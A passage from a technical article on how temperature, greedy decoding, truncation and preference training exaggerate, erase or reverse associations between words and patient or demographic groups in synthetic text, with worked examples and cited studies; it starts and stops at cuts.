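| Squaring token probabilities (T = 0.5) | 31% | 69% |
| Squaring whole-text probabilities | 52% | 48% |

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a short proof of the difference. With α = 1/T, temperature sampling gives a text the probability

P(w)^α / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_m)

where Z_t is the sum of the α-th powers of all the token probabilities at step t. These sums depend on the words already written. Whole-text sharpening instead divides every text by the same constant. In the example, the texts that begin with "had" go through an extra choice among three words, whose squared probabilities sum to 0.405. Dividing by 0.405 multiplies their probability by about 2.5, which is enough to put the falls ahead.

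Karan and Du wanted to sharpen the distribution over whole texts because doing so improved performance on mathematics and coding problems, where a highly probable answer is often correct. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that existing methods sample inaccurately from this sharpened distribution when given realistic amounts of computation. Lowering the temperature setting instead sharpens the distribution for each token separately.

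Early choices also constrain later ones. After "fainted", the model is likely to continue with "and lost consciousness" and less likely to mention a sore hip. Choosing "fainted" over "fell" can therefore also remove words that usually accompany "fell", even if those words had no close competitors. Repetition loops are an extreme case. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats, so greedy decoding cannot escape a loop once it starts.

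### How odd the most probable text can be

Most long texts have too many possible versions for anyone to check which is the canonical description. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a way to find it for translations. Adding a word always lowers a text's probability, so the search could abandon any partial translation that had become less probable than the best complete one so far. For 51.8 percent of the 2,169 English sentences tested, the most probable German translation was an empty text.

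Ordinary decoding rules avoided this result because they often failed to find the most probable translation. Greedy decoding missed it for 73.6 percent of the sentences, and beam search with 10 partial texts missed it for 57.7 percent. Neither produced any empty translations. Their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, were 29.3 and 30.3, compared with 2.1 for the exact search.

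Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious error in the model. Eikema and Aziz replied that one can learn little about the model as a whole from its mode. They drew 1,000 plain samples for each held-out sentence. Depending on the languages, the samples included an empty translation for 7 to 29 percent of the sentences, and in those cases only about one of the 1,000 samples was empty. Even the beam search translation was missing from the samples for 8 to 46 percent of the sentences. They concluded that the mode has so little probability that one can consider it "essentially arbitrary".

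Even a perfectly fitted model can have an odd mode. Yoshida and colleagues consider a scientific paper with 2^100 equally good abstracts, and training data that occasionally contains one of ten bad texts instead. Even if this happens once in a trillion examples, each bad text is more probable than any single good abstract. Clinical records could have the same problem. If 1 percent of complaint fields are blank, and no single wording reaches 1 percent for a certain kind of patient, the canonical description of that patient is a blank field.

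Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable responses of larger models. With LLaMA-7B, a general text predictor, the most probable response was empty for 70.7 percent of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, both versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to answer users. Empty responses were more common when the prompt allowed many different answers. This suggests that the most probable version of a long, loosely constrained note may be very strange, and that greedy decoding will usually produce something else.

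With short texts, however, Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable outputs of a translation model and a story model were nearly always fluent and relevant. They fixed the length at up to 12 tokens, and the finding held as long as the limit left room for a full sentence. A canonical chief complaint probably also reads like an ordinary one, so a reviewer checking synthetic complaints one at a time would have little reason to suspect that the proportions were wrong.

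## How sharper probabilities change a word-group association

A simple argument leads from canonical descriptions to exaggerated word-group associations:

1. A model gives a word a higher average probability for one patient group's records than for another's.
2. For each record, a mode-seeking decoding rule makes likely wordings more frequent and unlikely ones less frequent.
3. This pushes the word's frequencies in the two groups further apart.
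4. What is true of single records is also true of whole groups.
5. A mode-seeking rule therefore strengthens the word-group association.

The conclusion is true for some words but not others. Premise 1 is about the model, so the decoding rule is not responsible for it. Premise 2 is roughly true for a single word choice but can be false for a whole note. Whether Premise 3 is true depends on how one measures the association. Premise 4 is false for any group that mixes different kinds of record, as nearly every real patient group does.

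### A choice between two wordings

Suppose that all the records in a group are identical, and that the model chooses between two wordings, one with the word (probability p) and one without it (probability 1 − p). Temperature raises both probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them:

p(T) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

The odds of the word are p(T) divided by 1 − p(T). These two quantities have the same denominator, which cancels:

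odds(T) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

In other words, temperature divides the log-odds by T. Dividing group A's odds by group B's gives the rule for the association:

OR(T) = OR^(1/T)

Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the odds ratio, and T = 0.25 raises it to the fourth power. Odds ratios above or below 1 move further from 1, and an odds ratio of exactly 1 does not change.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the formula to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether forecast probabilities were accurate. Cox looked for the exponent that would make the forecasts match events. Accurate forecasts give an exponent of 1, while an exponent between 0 and 1 means that the "probabilities vary too much". If a model's own probabilities were accurate, its sharpened probabilities at T = 0.5 would give an exponent of 0.5. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who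 Gets Unmasked?*, derive the same power rule for diffusion language models, which need not write from left to right. For these models, the rule holds only if the choice of which position to fill next does not depend on the word drawn there. In tests on the model LLaDA, the slope relating the log-odds in generated stories to the model's own log-odds fell roughly as 1/T when positions were chosen this way, but changed much less under LLaDA's default method of choosing them.

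The table applies the rule to three pairs of starting probabilities, with the odds ratio in brackets.

| Decoding rule | 80% against 60% | 30% against 15% | 55% against 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 80% and 60% (2.67) | 30% and 15% (2.43) | 55% and 45% (1.49) |
| T = 0.5 | 94% and 69% (7.11) | 16% and 3% (5.90) | 60% and 40% (2.23) |
| T = 0.25 | 99.6% and 83.5% (50.6) | 3.3% and 0.1% (34.8) | 69% and 31% (4.98) |
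| Greedy | 100% and 100% (undefined) | 0% and 0% (undefined) | 100% and 0% (undefined) |

For the 80 and 60 percent pair, the odds are 4 and 1.5. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares them to 16 and 2.25, which correspond to 94 and 69 percent. The risk difference grows from 20 points to 25, and the odds ratio also rises, so the association is stronger by both measures. At T = 0.25 the odds ratio reaches 50.6, but the risk difference shrinks to 16 points because group A's probability is already close to 100 percent while group B's is still rising. At T = 0.1 the odds ratio would be about 18,000, with the word in practically all of group A's notes and 98 percent of group B's. Greedy decoding puts the word in every note, which removes the association.

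The odds ratio becomes so large because it gives equal weight to notes that contain the word and notes that lack it. At T = 0.25, about 0.4 percent of group A's notes lack the word, compared with 16.5 percent of group B's. That gap might matter to someone studying which notes omit the word, but someone counting how often it appears would find it in the large majority of notes for both groups.

For the pair that starts at 30 and 15 percent, lowering the temperature pushes both probabilities toward 0 rather than 100 percent. The risk difference falls from 15 percentage points to 12.5 at T = 0.5 and 3 at T = 0.25. The odds ratio rises, as does the risk ratio, which goes from 2 to 5.1 and then to about 34. Greedy decoding never writes the word for either group, so the generated text doesn't show the real twofold difference.

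Greedy decoding can turn a small difference between groups into the largest possible one. Suppose the model chooses between two words, and one of them has a probability of 55 percent in group A and 45 percent in group B. Greedy decoding writes that word in all of A's notes and none of B's. The same would happen at 51 and 49 percent, whereas a word at 99 percent in one group and 51 percent in the other would appear in every note. With two options, greedy decoding separates the groups only if their probabilities are on opposite sides of 50 percent, regardless of how far apart they are.

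Low temperature is a softer version of this. For two groups with nearly equal probabilities, temperature multiplies the risk difference by approximately

(1/T) × p(T)(1 − p(T)) / (p(1 − p))

At T = 0.5, this factor is above 1 when p is between about 26 and 74 percent, and below 1 outside that range. At T = 0.25, the range narrows to about 33 to 67 percent. Small gaps therefore widen within the range and shrink outside it.

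Something like the all-or-none outcome also occurs in practice. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluates language models that answer surveys as members of demographic groups. It reports that at low temperatures, the answers to several items collapsed onto "degenerate distributions". Raising the temperature greatly reduced the problem but produced more invalid answers, and the main evaluation used a temperature of 0.9.

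### One word against many

A model usually has many alternatives to a word, and temperature also changes the balance among those alternatives. Let r_j be the share of the remaining probability that goes to alternative j, so that the shares add up to 1. The odds of the word against everything else are then

odds(T) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T) / S, where S = Σ_j r_j^(1/T)

and the odds ratio between groups A and B is

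OR(T) = OR^(1/T) × S_B / S_A

With a single alternative, S equals 1 and the simple rule is exact. It is also exact with many alternatives if S is the same in both groups, for example because the alternatives have the same relative shares in each group. Otherwise it is an approximation.

At T = 0.5, S has a simple meaning. It is the probability that two independent draws from the alternatives give the same word, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, call the collision probability. Its inverse, N = 1/S, is an effective number of alternatives. Six equally likely alternatives give N = 6, and six very unequal ones might give N = 1.5. The rule at T = 0.5 becomes

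OR(0.5) = OR² × N_A / N_B

For "weakness" in the earlier example, the odds ratio under plain sampling is 1.5, and squaring it gives 2.25. The actual odds ratio at T = 0.5 is higher, at 2.25 × 1.92/1.60 = 2.70, because the older patients' alternatives ("fatigue" at 0.30 and "malaise" at 0.20, with N = 1.92) are more even than the younger patients' (0.45 and 0.15, with N = 1.60). The simple rule is exact if one counts only notes with "weakness" or "fatigue", because temperature always raises the ratio of two words' probabilities to the power 1/T.

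For other temperatures, S is closely related to Rényi entropy, a family of measures of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) makes a similar connection while studying how predictable words are to human readers. The effect of temperature on a word's predictability depends on the rest of the distribution as well as the word's own probability.

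High-probability decoding can create an association between a word and a patient group even when the model gives that word the same probability in every group, because the probabilities of the other words may differ. Suppose the model gives "dizziness" a probability of 0.4 for every patient. For older patients, the remaining 0.6 is spread equally over six other words. For younger patients, it all goes to one word. Always choosing the most probable word would then produce "dizziness" for every older patient and for no younger patient.

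| Decoding rule | "Dizziness", older | "Dizziness", younger | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| T = 0.5 | 73% | 31% | 6 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | undefined |

This is the surface form competition that Holtzman and colleagues described, except that here it affects one group more than the other. For example, the main alternative to "dizziness" might have one standard name among younger patients, while the main alternative among older patients has six. Greedy decoding would then make "dizziness" look like a complaint of old age, even if it were equally common in both groups in the real notes and in the model's probabilities.

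The example also shows that when there are more than two options, a word can win with a probability below 50 percent, because it only has to be more probable than any other single option. With enough options, a word could win with a probability of 5 percent.

A word that disappears under greedy decoding can first become more likely as the temperature falls. Mattei and Loureiro show that, for a single choice, lowering the temperature makes a distribution more concentrated by most reasonable measures, and it never changes the ranking of the options. But the second-ranked option can gain probability from the options below it before losing probability to the one above. For younger patients, the probability of "weakness" rises from 40 percent under plain sampling to 42 percent at T = 0.5, then falls to 38 percent at T = 0.25 and to zero under greedy decoding. A test at one moderate temperature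 might therefore fail to show that a lower temperature would eliminate a word.

Truncation with top-k or top-p sampling instead multiplies all the surviving probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between any two surviving words stays the same. It exaggerates a difference between groups when a word survives in one group but not in the other. With a top-p threshold of 0.83, the older patients' top two words total only 0.80, so "malaise" keeps its 20 percent probability. The younger patients' top two words total 0.85, so "malaise" drops out. A difference of 20 against 15 percent becomes 20 against 0, even though this setting removes no more than 15 percent of either group's probability.

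### From one choice to a whole note

The formulas so far cover a single choice of the next word, given the same preceding words. A note results from many such choices, and a word can enter it in several ways.

Suppose a complaint reads "hip pain", and the model can either stop there or continue with "after". The probability of continuing is 0.6 for older patients and 0.4 for younger ones. After "after", the next word is "fall" with probability 0.6 in both groups and "accident" otherwise. Under plain sampling, "fall" appears in 36 percent of the older patients' complaints (0.6 × 0.6) and 24 percent of the younger patients' (0.4 × 0.6). Greedy decoding writes "hip pain after fall" for every older patient, because each step has a probability above one half, and "hip pain" for every younger one. If the model had chosen whether to include "fall" in a single step with probabilities of 36 and 24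 percent, greedy decoding would omit the word for both groups, because both probabilities are below one half. Sampling at T = 0.5 changes the shares to 48 and 21 percent and raises the odds ratio from 1.78 to 3.40, slightly more than the square of 1.78.

A word also has more chances to appear in a long note. Suppose a note has 50 places where a word might occur, and the word has an independent 2 percent chance at each place for one group and 1 percent for the other. Plain sampling puts the word in about 64 percent of the first group's notes and 39 percent of the second's. Greedy decoding puts it in none if some other word is more probable at each place. The share of sampled notes that contain a word is therefore a poor guide to whether the word will still appear under high-probability decoding.

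The output of greedy decoding also depends on the order in which a model makes its choices. Che and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no choices, which could stand for whether a note mentions a fall and whether it mentions dizziness. The probabilities are 0.35 for both, 0.25 for a fall alone, 0 for dizziness alone and 0.40 for neither. If the model decides on the fall first, the probability of mentioning it is 0.60, so greedy decoding includes it and then adds dizziness, which now has a probability of 0.58. If the model decides on dizziness first, the probability of mentioning it is only 0.35, so greedy decoding leaves out dizziness and then the fall. Plain sampling would give the same mixture of notes in either order. For a model that writes from left to right, this suggests that rearranging the headings in a note template could change which words appear, and for which group, even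 if the model's probabilities are consistent.

Lowering the temperature does not even guarantee less variety in whole texts, which is a problem for premise 2. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-word text in which one opening, with a probability of 51 percent, leads to a nearly even choice of second word, while the other leads to a nearly certain one. Lowering the temperature makes the first opening more common, so more texts reach the uncertain choice. At some temperatures, this outweighs the sharpening of each step, and the entropy rises slightly, from 1.54 bits at T = 0.2 to 1.55 bits at T = 0.1. It is unknown how often the effects in these examples arise in clinical text, but the examples rule out any general formula based only on the word's overall frequency.

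### Groups that mix many kinds of record

A group such as "patients over 80" contains people with broken hips, chest infections and kidney stones. The model may give "fall" a high probability for the broken hips and almost none for the rest. Under plain sampling, the word's expected share of a group's notes is the average of these probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it is the share of records for which the word wins. (In a longer note, the word "wins" if it appears anywhere in the greedy output for that record.)

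Consider 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, with a single choice between two wordings for each:

| Patient group | Records | Probability of "fall" | Expected notes, plain sampling | Notes, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 100 |
| Older | 900 | 0.014 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Younger | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Younger | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Younger | 970 | 0.002 | 1.9 | 0 |

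Plain sampling gives the word to 92.6 older patients and 11.9 younger ones on average, which is close to the rates Lee found for "fall" in real complaints. Greedy decoding gives it to 100 and 10, which raises the odds ratio from 8.4 to 11.0 and the risk difference from 8.1 to 9.0 points. The total number of notes containing the word rises from about 105 to 110, and each group's rate remains believable, so an analyst would have no hint that greedy decoding has given the word to every older patient with a certain kind of record and to no other older patients.

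Greedy decoding effectively rounds each record's probability p of using the word. If the word is the most likely choice, p rises to 1, a gain of 1 − p; otherwise it falls to 0, a loss of p. In the older group, rounding up adds 20 expected notes with the word and rounding down removes 12.6, for a net gain of 7.4. In the younger group, rounding up adds 4 and rounding down removes 5.9, for a net loss of 1.9. The association grows because the older group, whose notes already contained the word more often, gains notes with the word while the younger group loses them.

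Low temperature does this gradually, though not always in one direction:

| Decoding rule | Older, per 1,000 | Younger, per 1,000 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 92.6 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| T = 0.5 | 94.3 | 8.1 | 12.7 |
| T = 0.25 | 99.6 | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| Greedy | 100 | 10 | 11.0 |

The odds ratio is higher at T = 0.5 and T = 0.25 than under greedy decoding, so greedy decoding does not necessarily exaggerate the association most. At T = 0.5, the younger patients' 20 records with a probability of 0.2 have already lost most of their notes containing the word, while the probability for the 10 records at 0.6 has risen only to 0.69. As the temperature falls further, the probability for these 10 records keeps rising toward 1 and the ratio falls.

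At T = 0.5, the power rule would give an odds ratio of about 71, the square of the original 8.4, but the actual odds ratio is 12.7. The rule still holds for any two individual records in the example. It doesn't carry over to groups because averaging probabilities and then calculating an odds ratio gives a different result from calculating odds ratios and then averaging them.

Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio noncollapsibility. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, notes that it can occur without confounding and that the risk ratio does not have it. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give an example with two groups that have the same mix of background characteristics. The odds ratio between the groups is 10 at every level of the background variable but only about 1.6 overall, because most people's background makes the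 outcome nearly certain or nearly impossible whichever group they are in.

The outcome in that example could also be a word in a note, with patients whose records vary in the same way. At T = 0.5, the odds ratio for each kind of record rises from 10 to 100, but the odds ratio for the groups stays at 1.6. Greedy decoding also gives 1.6, because within each group the probability it adds by rounding up almost exactly equals the probability it removes by rounding down. Premise 4 is therefore wrong even when the groups have identical mixes of records and every record follows the power rule.

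The rounding also clarifies Lee's remark that the network amplifies common associations and weakens less common ones. The effect depends on how common a word is for a given kind of record, not overall. In the mixture example, "fall" appears in only 9 percent of one group's notes and 1 percent of the other's, yet greedy decoding preserves it and strengthens its link to old age. Greedy decoding erases a much more common word if its probability is 30 percent for every record in one group and 15 percent for every record in the other. It should therefore tend to keep words tied closely to a few diagnoses and drop words that staff use occasionally for all sorts of patients.

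Text classifiers have a similar problem, because they also turn a probability into a yes or a no. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, compared such labels with expert judgments of which values appear in news articles and party manifestos. The experts found an appeal to novelty and excitement in 6.9 percent of manifesto sentences and 2.1 percent of news sentences, a gap of 4.8 points. The main classifier's labels gave a gap of 8.5 points when its threshold was set for the best score on individual sentences. Differences between languages, however, shrank under every threshold they tried. The comparison with decoding is imperfect, because a classifier also makes mistakes and uses a fixed threshold, whereas the probability a word needs under greedy decoding depends on its most probable alternative for that record. But it shows on real text that turning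 probabilities into yes-or-no decisions can either exaggerate or shrink differences between groups.

### Associations that appear from nothing or change sign

Greedy decoding produces a word only in records where it is the most probable choice, so two groups with the same average probability can end up with very different word counts. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.3 for every record in group A. In group B, it gives 0.6 for half the records and 0 for the other half. Under plain sampling, the word appears in 30 percent of the notes in each group. Under greedy decoding, it appears in none of A's notes and 50 percent of B's. At T = 0.5, the shares are 16 and 35 percent, which raises the odds ratio from 1 under plain sampling to 2.9.

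This could happen simply because one group's records are less complete. Suppose half the patients in each group have an injury, and staff write the word for 60 percent of those patients and none of the others. If the injury codes are recorded, an accurate model assigns the word a probability of 0.6 for injured patients and 0 for the rest. If the codes are missing, the model can't distinguish between the patients and assigns 0.3 to everyone, which is also accurate. Greedy decoding would then give the word to half of the group with recorded codes and to nobody in the group without them, even though both groups have the same injuries and the same real notes. Some of Lee's records also lacked a diagnosis, but he does not report whether this was more common in some age groups.

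An association can also change direction. Suppose the word's probability is 0.4 for every record in group A, while in group B it is 0.9 for 30 percent of records and 0 for the rest. Plain sampling gives the word to 40 percent of A and 27 percent of B. Greedy decoding gives it to 0 percent of A and 30 percent of B, which reverses the association. At T = 0.5 the figures are 31 and 30 percent, so the association almost disappears, and it reverses below a temperature of about 0.47. Someone who tested only T = 0.5 would conclude that this setting weakens the link and could miss the reversal at lower temperatures, such as T = 0.25, where the figures are 16 and 30 percent.

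Simulated surveys also show false group differences of this kind. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four language models to answer questions as people with given demographic traits. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. On questions about cultural values, up to 41 percent of cases showed splits that do not exist among real people. In one example, political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues kept the decoding settings fixed, so these results do not show how much of the exaggeration was already in the models' probabilities.

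### Conditions for each outcome

For greedy decoding, two numbers per group are enough to determine what happens to the association. Let M be the average probability of the word over a group's records, which is its expected share under plain sampling, and let F be the share of records for which the word wins. Label the groups so that M_A is at least as large as M_B. Measured by the risk difference, the outcomes are:

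| Outcome | Condition | Example, plain sampling | Same example, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | F_A − F_B > M_A − M_B > 0 | 55% and 45% | 100% and 0% |
| Weakened | 0 < F_A − F_B < M_A − M_B | 65% and 24% | 50% and 40% |
| Lost | F_A = F_B, M_A > M_B | 30% and 15% | 0% and 0% |
| Created | M_A = M_B, F_A ≠ F_B | 30% and 30% | 0% and 50% |
| Reversed | M_A > M_B, F_A < F_B | 40% and 27% | 0% and 30% |

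In the example where the association weakens, half of group A's records give the word a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.4, while 40 percent of group B's records give it 0.6 and the rest 0. Rounding removes the word from all the notes generated from group A's 0.4 records and adds it to all those generated from group B's 0.6 records. The odds ratio also falls, from 5.9 to 1.5.

Sharper probabilities are most likely to strengthen an association when the word is the standard description of a condition that is more common in one group. The word is then chosen for records with that condition and for almost no others, and it appears in few notes from the second group. A word that is only somewhat more probable in one group, and is not the most probable choice for any record, will usually disappear. An association can be created or reversed only if the word's probability is concentrated in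 one group and spread thinly in the other, or if the alternatives are strong in one group and divided among many words in the other.

Low temperature needs more information than M and F, since the size of each record's probability still matters. For groups in which all records are alike, the odds ratio rises above its original value when

OR^(1/T − 1) > S_A / S_B

With only one alternative to the word, the right-hand side is 1, so any odds ratio above 1 gets larger. With several alternatives, the association can weaken or reverse if group A's remaining probability is concentrated on one likely alternative and group B's is spread across many. For mixed groups, one has to apply the temperature to each record's probabilities, average the results within each group, and then compare the groups.

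## Is it the decoding rule or the model?

In Lee's synthetic complaints, the link between "fall" and old age was about twice as strong as in the real ones, but that comparison cannot show why. Greedy decoding may have caused the whole increase, or the network may have learned too strong a link during training, in which case plain sampling would have exaggerated it too. The cause matters because a hospital can change a temperature setting in a minute, while correcting a model's probabilities usually takes more data and training.

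### Splitting an amplification into two shares

Amplification can be judged against three references. Authentic text shows how staff described real patients. Plain samples from the model show what the model learned. Real-world prevalence is how common a condition is in each group, whether or not anyone recorded it.

With odds ratios (OR) on a logarithmic scale, the split is a matter of subtraction:

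total amplification = log OR(generated) − log OR(authentic)

model's share = log OR(plain samples) − log OR(authentic)

decoder's share = log OR(generated) − log OR(plain samples)

The two shares always add up to the total, because the plain-sampling term cancels. For "fall", the total is log(16.8/8.4) = 0.69. Lee did not report how often the word appeared under plain sampling, so the table shows the split for several possible values.

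| Odds ratio under plain sampling (hypothetical) | Model's share | Decoder's share |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | −0.34 | 1.03 |
| 8.4 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 12.0 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 20.0 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

The model's share or the decoding rule's share of the exaggeration can be negative. Greedy decoding can exaggerate a link even if the model learned it too weakly, or partly offset the exaggeration if the model learned it too strongly. When greedy decoding leaves the odds ratio undefined, the same subtraction works with risk differences.

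Measuring against real-world prevalence can lead to a different conclusion. The closest proxy for prevalence in Lee's data is the odds ratio for a diagnosis of a fall, 12.71. Compared with that, the authentic complaints understate the link with age by 0.41 on the log scale, and the synthetic ones overstate it by 0.28. A researcher studying how often old people fall could therefore argue that the synthetic text is slightly more accurate, but that argument would not hold for a researcher studying what staff type at the front desk.

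The comparison is also fair only if all the texts describe the same records. Che and colleagues, citing Seshadri, Singh and Elazar's *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), warn that using training data as the reference can create apparent amplification when the prompts differ from the text the model learned from.

Suppose a perfectly fitted model writes "fall" in 80 percent of notes for patients with an injury code and 5 percent of notes for everyone else, regardless of age. In the training data, 10 percent of older patients and 5 percent of younger ones have the code, so the odds ratio for "fall" between older and younger patients is 1.5. If the model then generates notes for a hospital where 20 percent of older patients and still 5 percent of younger ones have the code, the odds ratio rises to 2.6 under plain sampling, although neither the model nor the decoding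 rule has exaggerated the link. Lee avoided this problem by comparing real and synthetic complaints for the same visits.

### Models that narrow before decoding begins

Ordinary training rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, but most people use models that have gone through post-training as well. Developers often collect people's judgments of which of two responses is better, and then train the model to produce responses that people would prefer. To keep it from drifting too far, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Skobelev and colleagues give the standard formula for the best possible result of this training:

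P_new(w | r) ∝ P_old(w | r) × exp(reward(w, r) / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Skobelev and colleagues also point to a 2025 paper by Zhang and others, which reports that the people who judge responses tend to favour those that the original model found more probable, even between equally correct ones. If this habit adds c × log P_old to the reward, then two equally good wordings end up with

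P_new ∝ P_old^(1 + c/λ)

This is the same kind of sharpening that low temperature produces, but it applies to whole texts and is part of the model. With c equal to λ, the exponent is 2. In the earlier example, where the word had probabilities of 80 and 60 percent, the odds ratio would rise from 2.7 to 7.1 even under plain sampling. If the user also sets T = 0.5, the exponents multiply and the odds ratio reaches about 51 (assuming a single choice between two words). On the log scale, the model would add 0.98 to the odds ratio and the decoder would add 1.96.

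The amount of narrowing seems to vary a lot. According to the literature Skobelev and colleagues review, training on human preferences reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference for general instructions. Some model families lost most of their variety when they learned from example responses, and others lost it in the later preference training.

In a September 2026 study, Skobelev and colleagues tested whether further training on real human answers undoes the narrowing. They trained four small instruction-following models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt paired a description of a demographic group with a survey question. They read the probabilities of the answer options directly from the model, so no decoding rule affected the results.

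They measured variety with the collision ratio, which is the probability that two answers from the model match divided by the probability that two people in that group give the same answer. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices. Before the extra training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys.

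Small training sets sometimes made the narrowing worse. The smaller Qwen model started closest to the human level, but its ratio on one US survey rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered. This happened partly because estimation errors don't cancel out in this measure. If the true split is 50–50 and repeated training runs give 60–40 half the time and 40–60 the other half, the average is right, but the chance of a match is 0.52 in every run instead of 0.50. In a separate test on computer programs, both Qwen models started out too varied, and training reduced their variety toward the human level. Narrowing is therefore common in instruction-following models but not inevitable.

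A model can produce the right amount of variety and still get the associations between words and patient groups wrong. If a word appears in 70 percent of older patients' notes and 30 percent of younger patients' notes, a model that reverses these percentages still has a collision ratio of exactly 1 in both groups. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in variety disappears as a model's whole distribution approaches the real one, and in that limit the associations would be right too. But a median ratio near 1 is weaker evidence of correct associations than a close match between the distributions. Free-text notes also have far more possible wordings than a survey question has answers, so a hospital would probably need many more than 3,000 examples.

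### Top predictions against full distributions

The standard way of measuring amplification comes from research on images. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied a program that labels photographs with an activity and the people and objects involved in it. For each activity, they measured amplification as the increase in the majority gender's share of the main role from the training labels to the program's predictions. Men were the cooks in 33 percent of the training images of cooking but 16 percent of the predictions. The majority gender's share rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and by 7.2 points for activities that were already at least 70 percent one gender.

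The program that Zhao and colleagues tested always output its most probable labelling, which is the equivalent of choosing the most probable text. They therefore measured the total amplification and could not tell how much of it came from always taking the top answer.

Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, separated the effect of the decoding rule from that of the model on the same image collection. They calculated the gender shares once from the top predictions and once from the full probabilities. The second calculation gives the shares that plain sampling would produce on average.

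| Average amplification | Full distribution | Top predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.032 | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| After correction | −0.005 | 0.067 | 0.072 |

Before the correction, about a third of the amplification was already in the model's probabilities, and taking the top answer added the rest. (The total amplification in the top predictions was nearly twice Zhao and colleagues' average, which came from different test images.) The correction changed the model's probabilities as little as needed to keep each activity's gender ratio near the training ratio. It removed essentially all of the model's share, but the part due to taking the top answer grew slightly. In clinical text, too, better probabilities alone would probably leave much of the distortion from greedy decoding in place.

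Zhao and colleagues' own fix adjusts the predictions instead. It repeatedly changes the scores of the gendered labels and predicts again, aiming to bring each activity's gender ratio within five points of the ratio in the training data. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5 percent for activities and by 47.5 percent for objects in a second recognition task, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the method needs predictions for many images at once, because a gender ratio can't be calculated from a single image.

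It is unclear why the full distribution was skewed. Jia and colleagues noticed that the probabilities became more extreme as the model began to overfit, or memorize its training images, and they suspect that overfitting is one of the main causes.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, tie the problem more closely to sampling. They imagine a collection of photographs of female healthcare workers, with twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the photographs to show which is which. The most accurate program labels every new photograph "nurse". If a program samples its labels instead, it labels two thirds of the new photographs "nurse", which keeps the original ratio but gets more individual photographs wrong.

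Their main interest is what happens when model output goes back into the training data, as synthetic notes might. Suppose that each round adds m human-labelled examples and k model-labelled ones, and that a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ on average. They prove that the bias can then never drift from its original level by more than

((m + k) / m) × δ

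The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model examples, and 5δ with four model examples for each human one. If a model's probabilities are close to the real ones, sampling guarantees a small δ for any measure of bias, but taking the top answer does not. In the paper's experiments with language models, toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds, and sampling was much more stable than beam search.

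Taori and Hashimoto stabilized beam search by deliberately overfitting the language model, although Jia and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes amplification. The two findings are compatible. An overfitted model may assign far too much probability to each top answer, while its top answers across many cases still occur in about the right proportions, as samples would. Its probabilities for any one record would still be wrong, so overfitting is a doubtful remedy for clinical text.

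### One model, several decoding rules

The cleanest way to measure the decoding rule's effect is to keep the model and prompts fixed and change only the rule. Roberts and colleagues' comparison of sampling and beam search does not quite do this, because the beam-search model had much less training. Sampling recovered 35 percent of uses of "she" and 33 percent of uses of "her", compared with 4 and 2 percent under beam search. Beam search also replaced some female pronouns with male ones but never the reverse. However, a barely trained model may well fall back on common pronouns under any decoding rule.

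Roberts and colleagues found a shift toward the more common gender at low temperature and under beam search. This is better evidence, because those experiments used fully trained models and changed only the decoding rule. The model itself seems to have contributed little to the shift. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could not tell plain samples from human translations, but it identified beam-search output more than 60 percent of the time. The decoding rule therefore probably caused most of the shift, although the paper reports overall pronoun rates and not an odds ratio between groups.

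Che and colleagues' October 2026 study measures the decoder's share most directly, but it tests diffusion language models, which are an unusual kind. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. At each step, the software selects which blanks to fill and which words to put in them. Che and colleagues asked two such models, LLaDA and Dream, for short stories about people in 60 occupations, using three prompts per occupation and 20 stories per prompt. They also measured the probability each model assigned to a female main character before any blanks were filled. These probabilities agreed closely with the results from stories sampled one word at a time at T = 1 (rank correlations of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream).

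They then fitted a line across the prompts:

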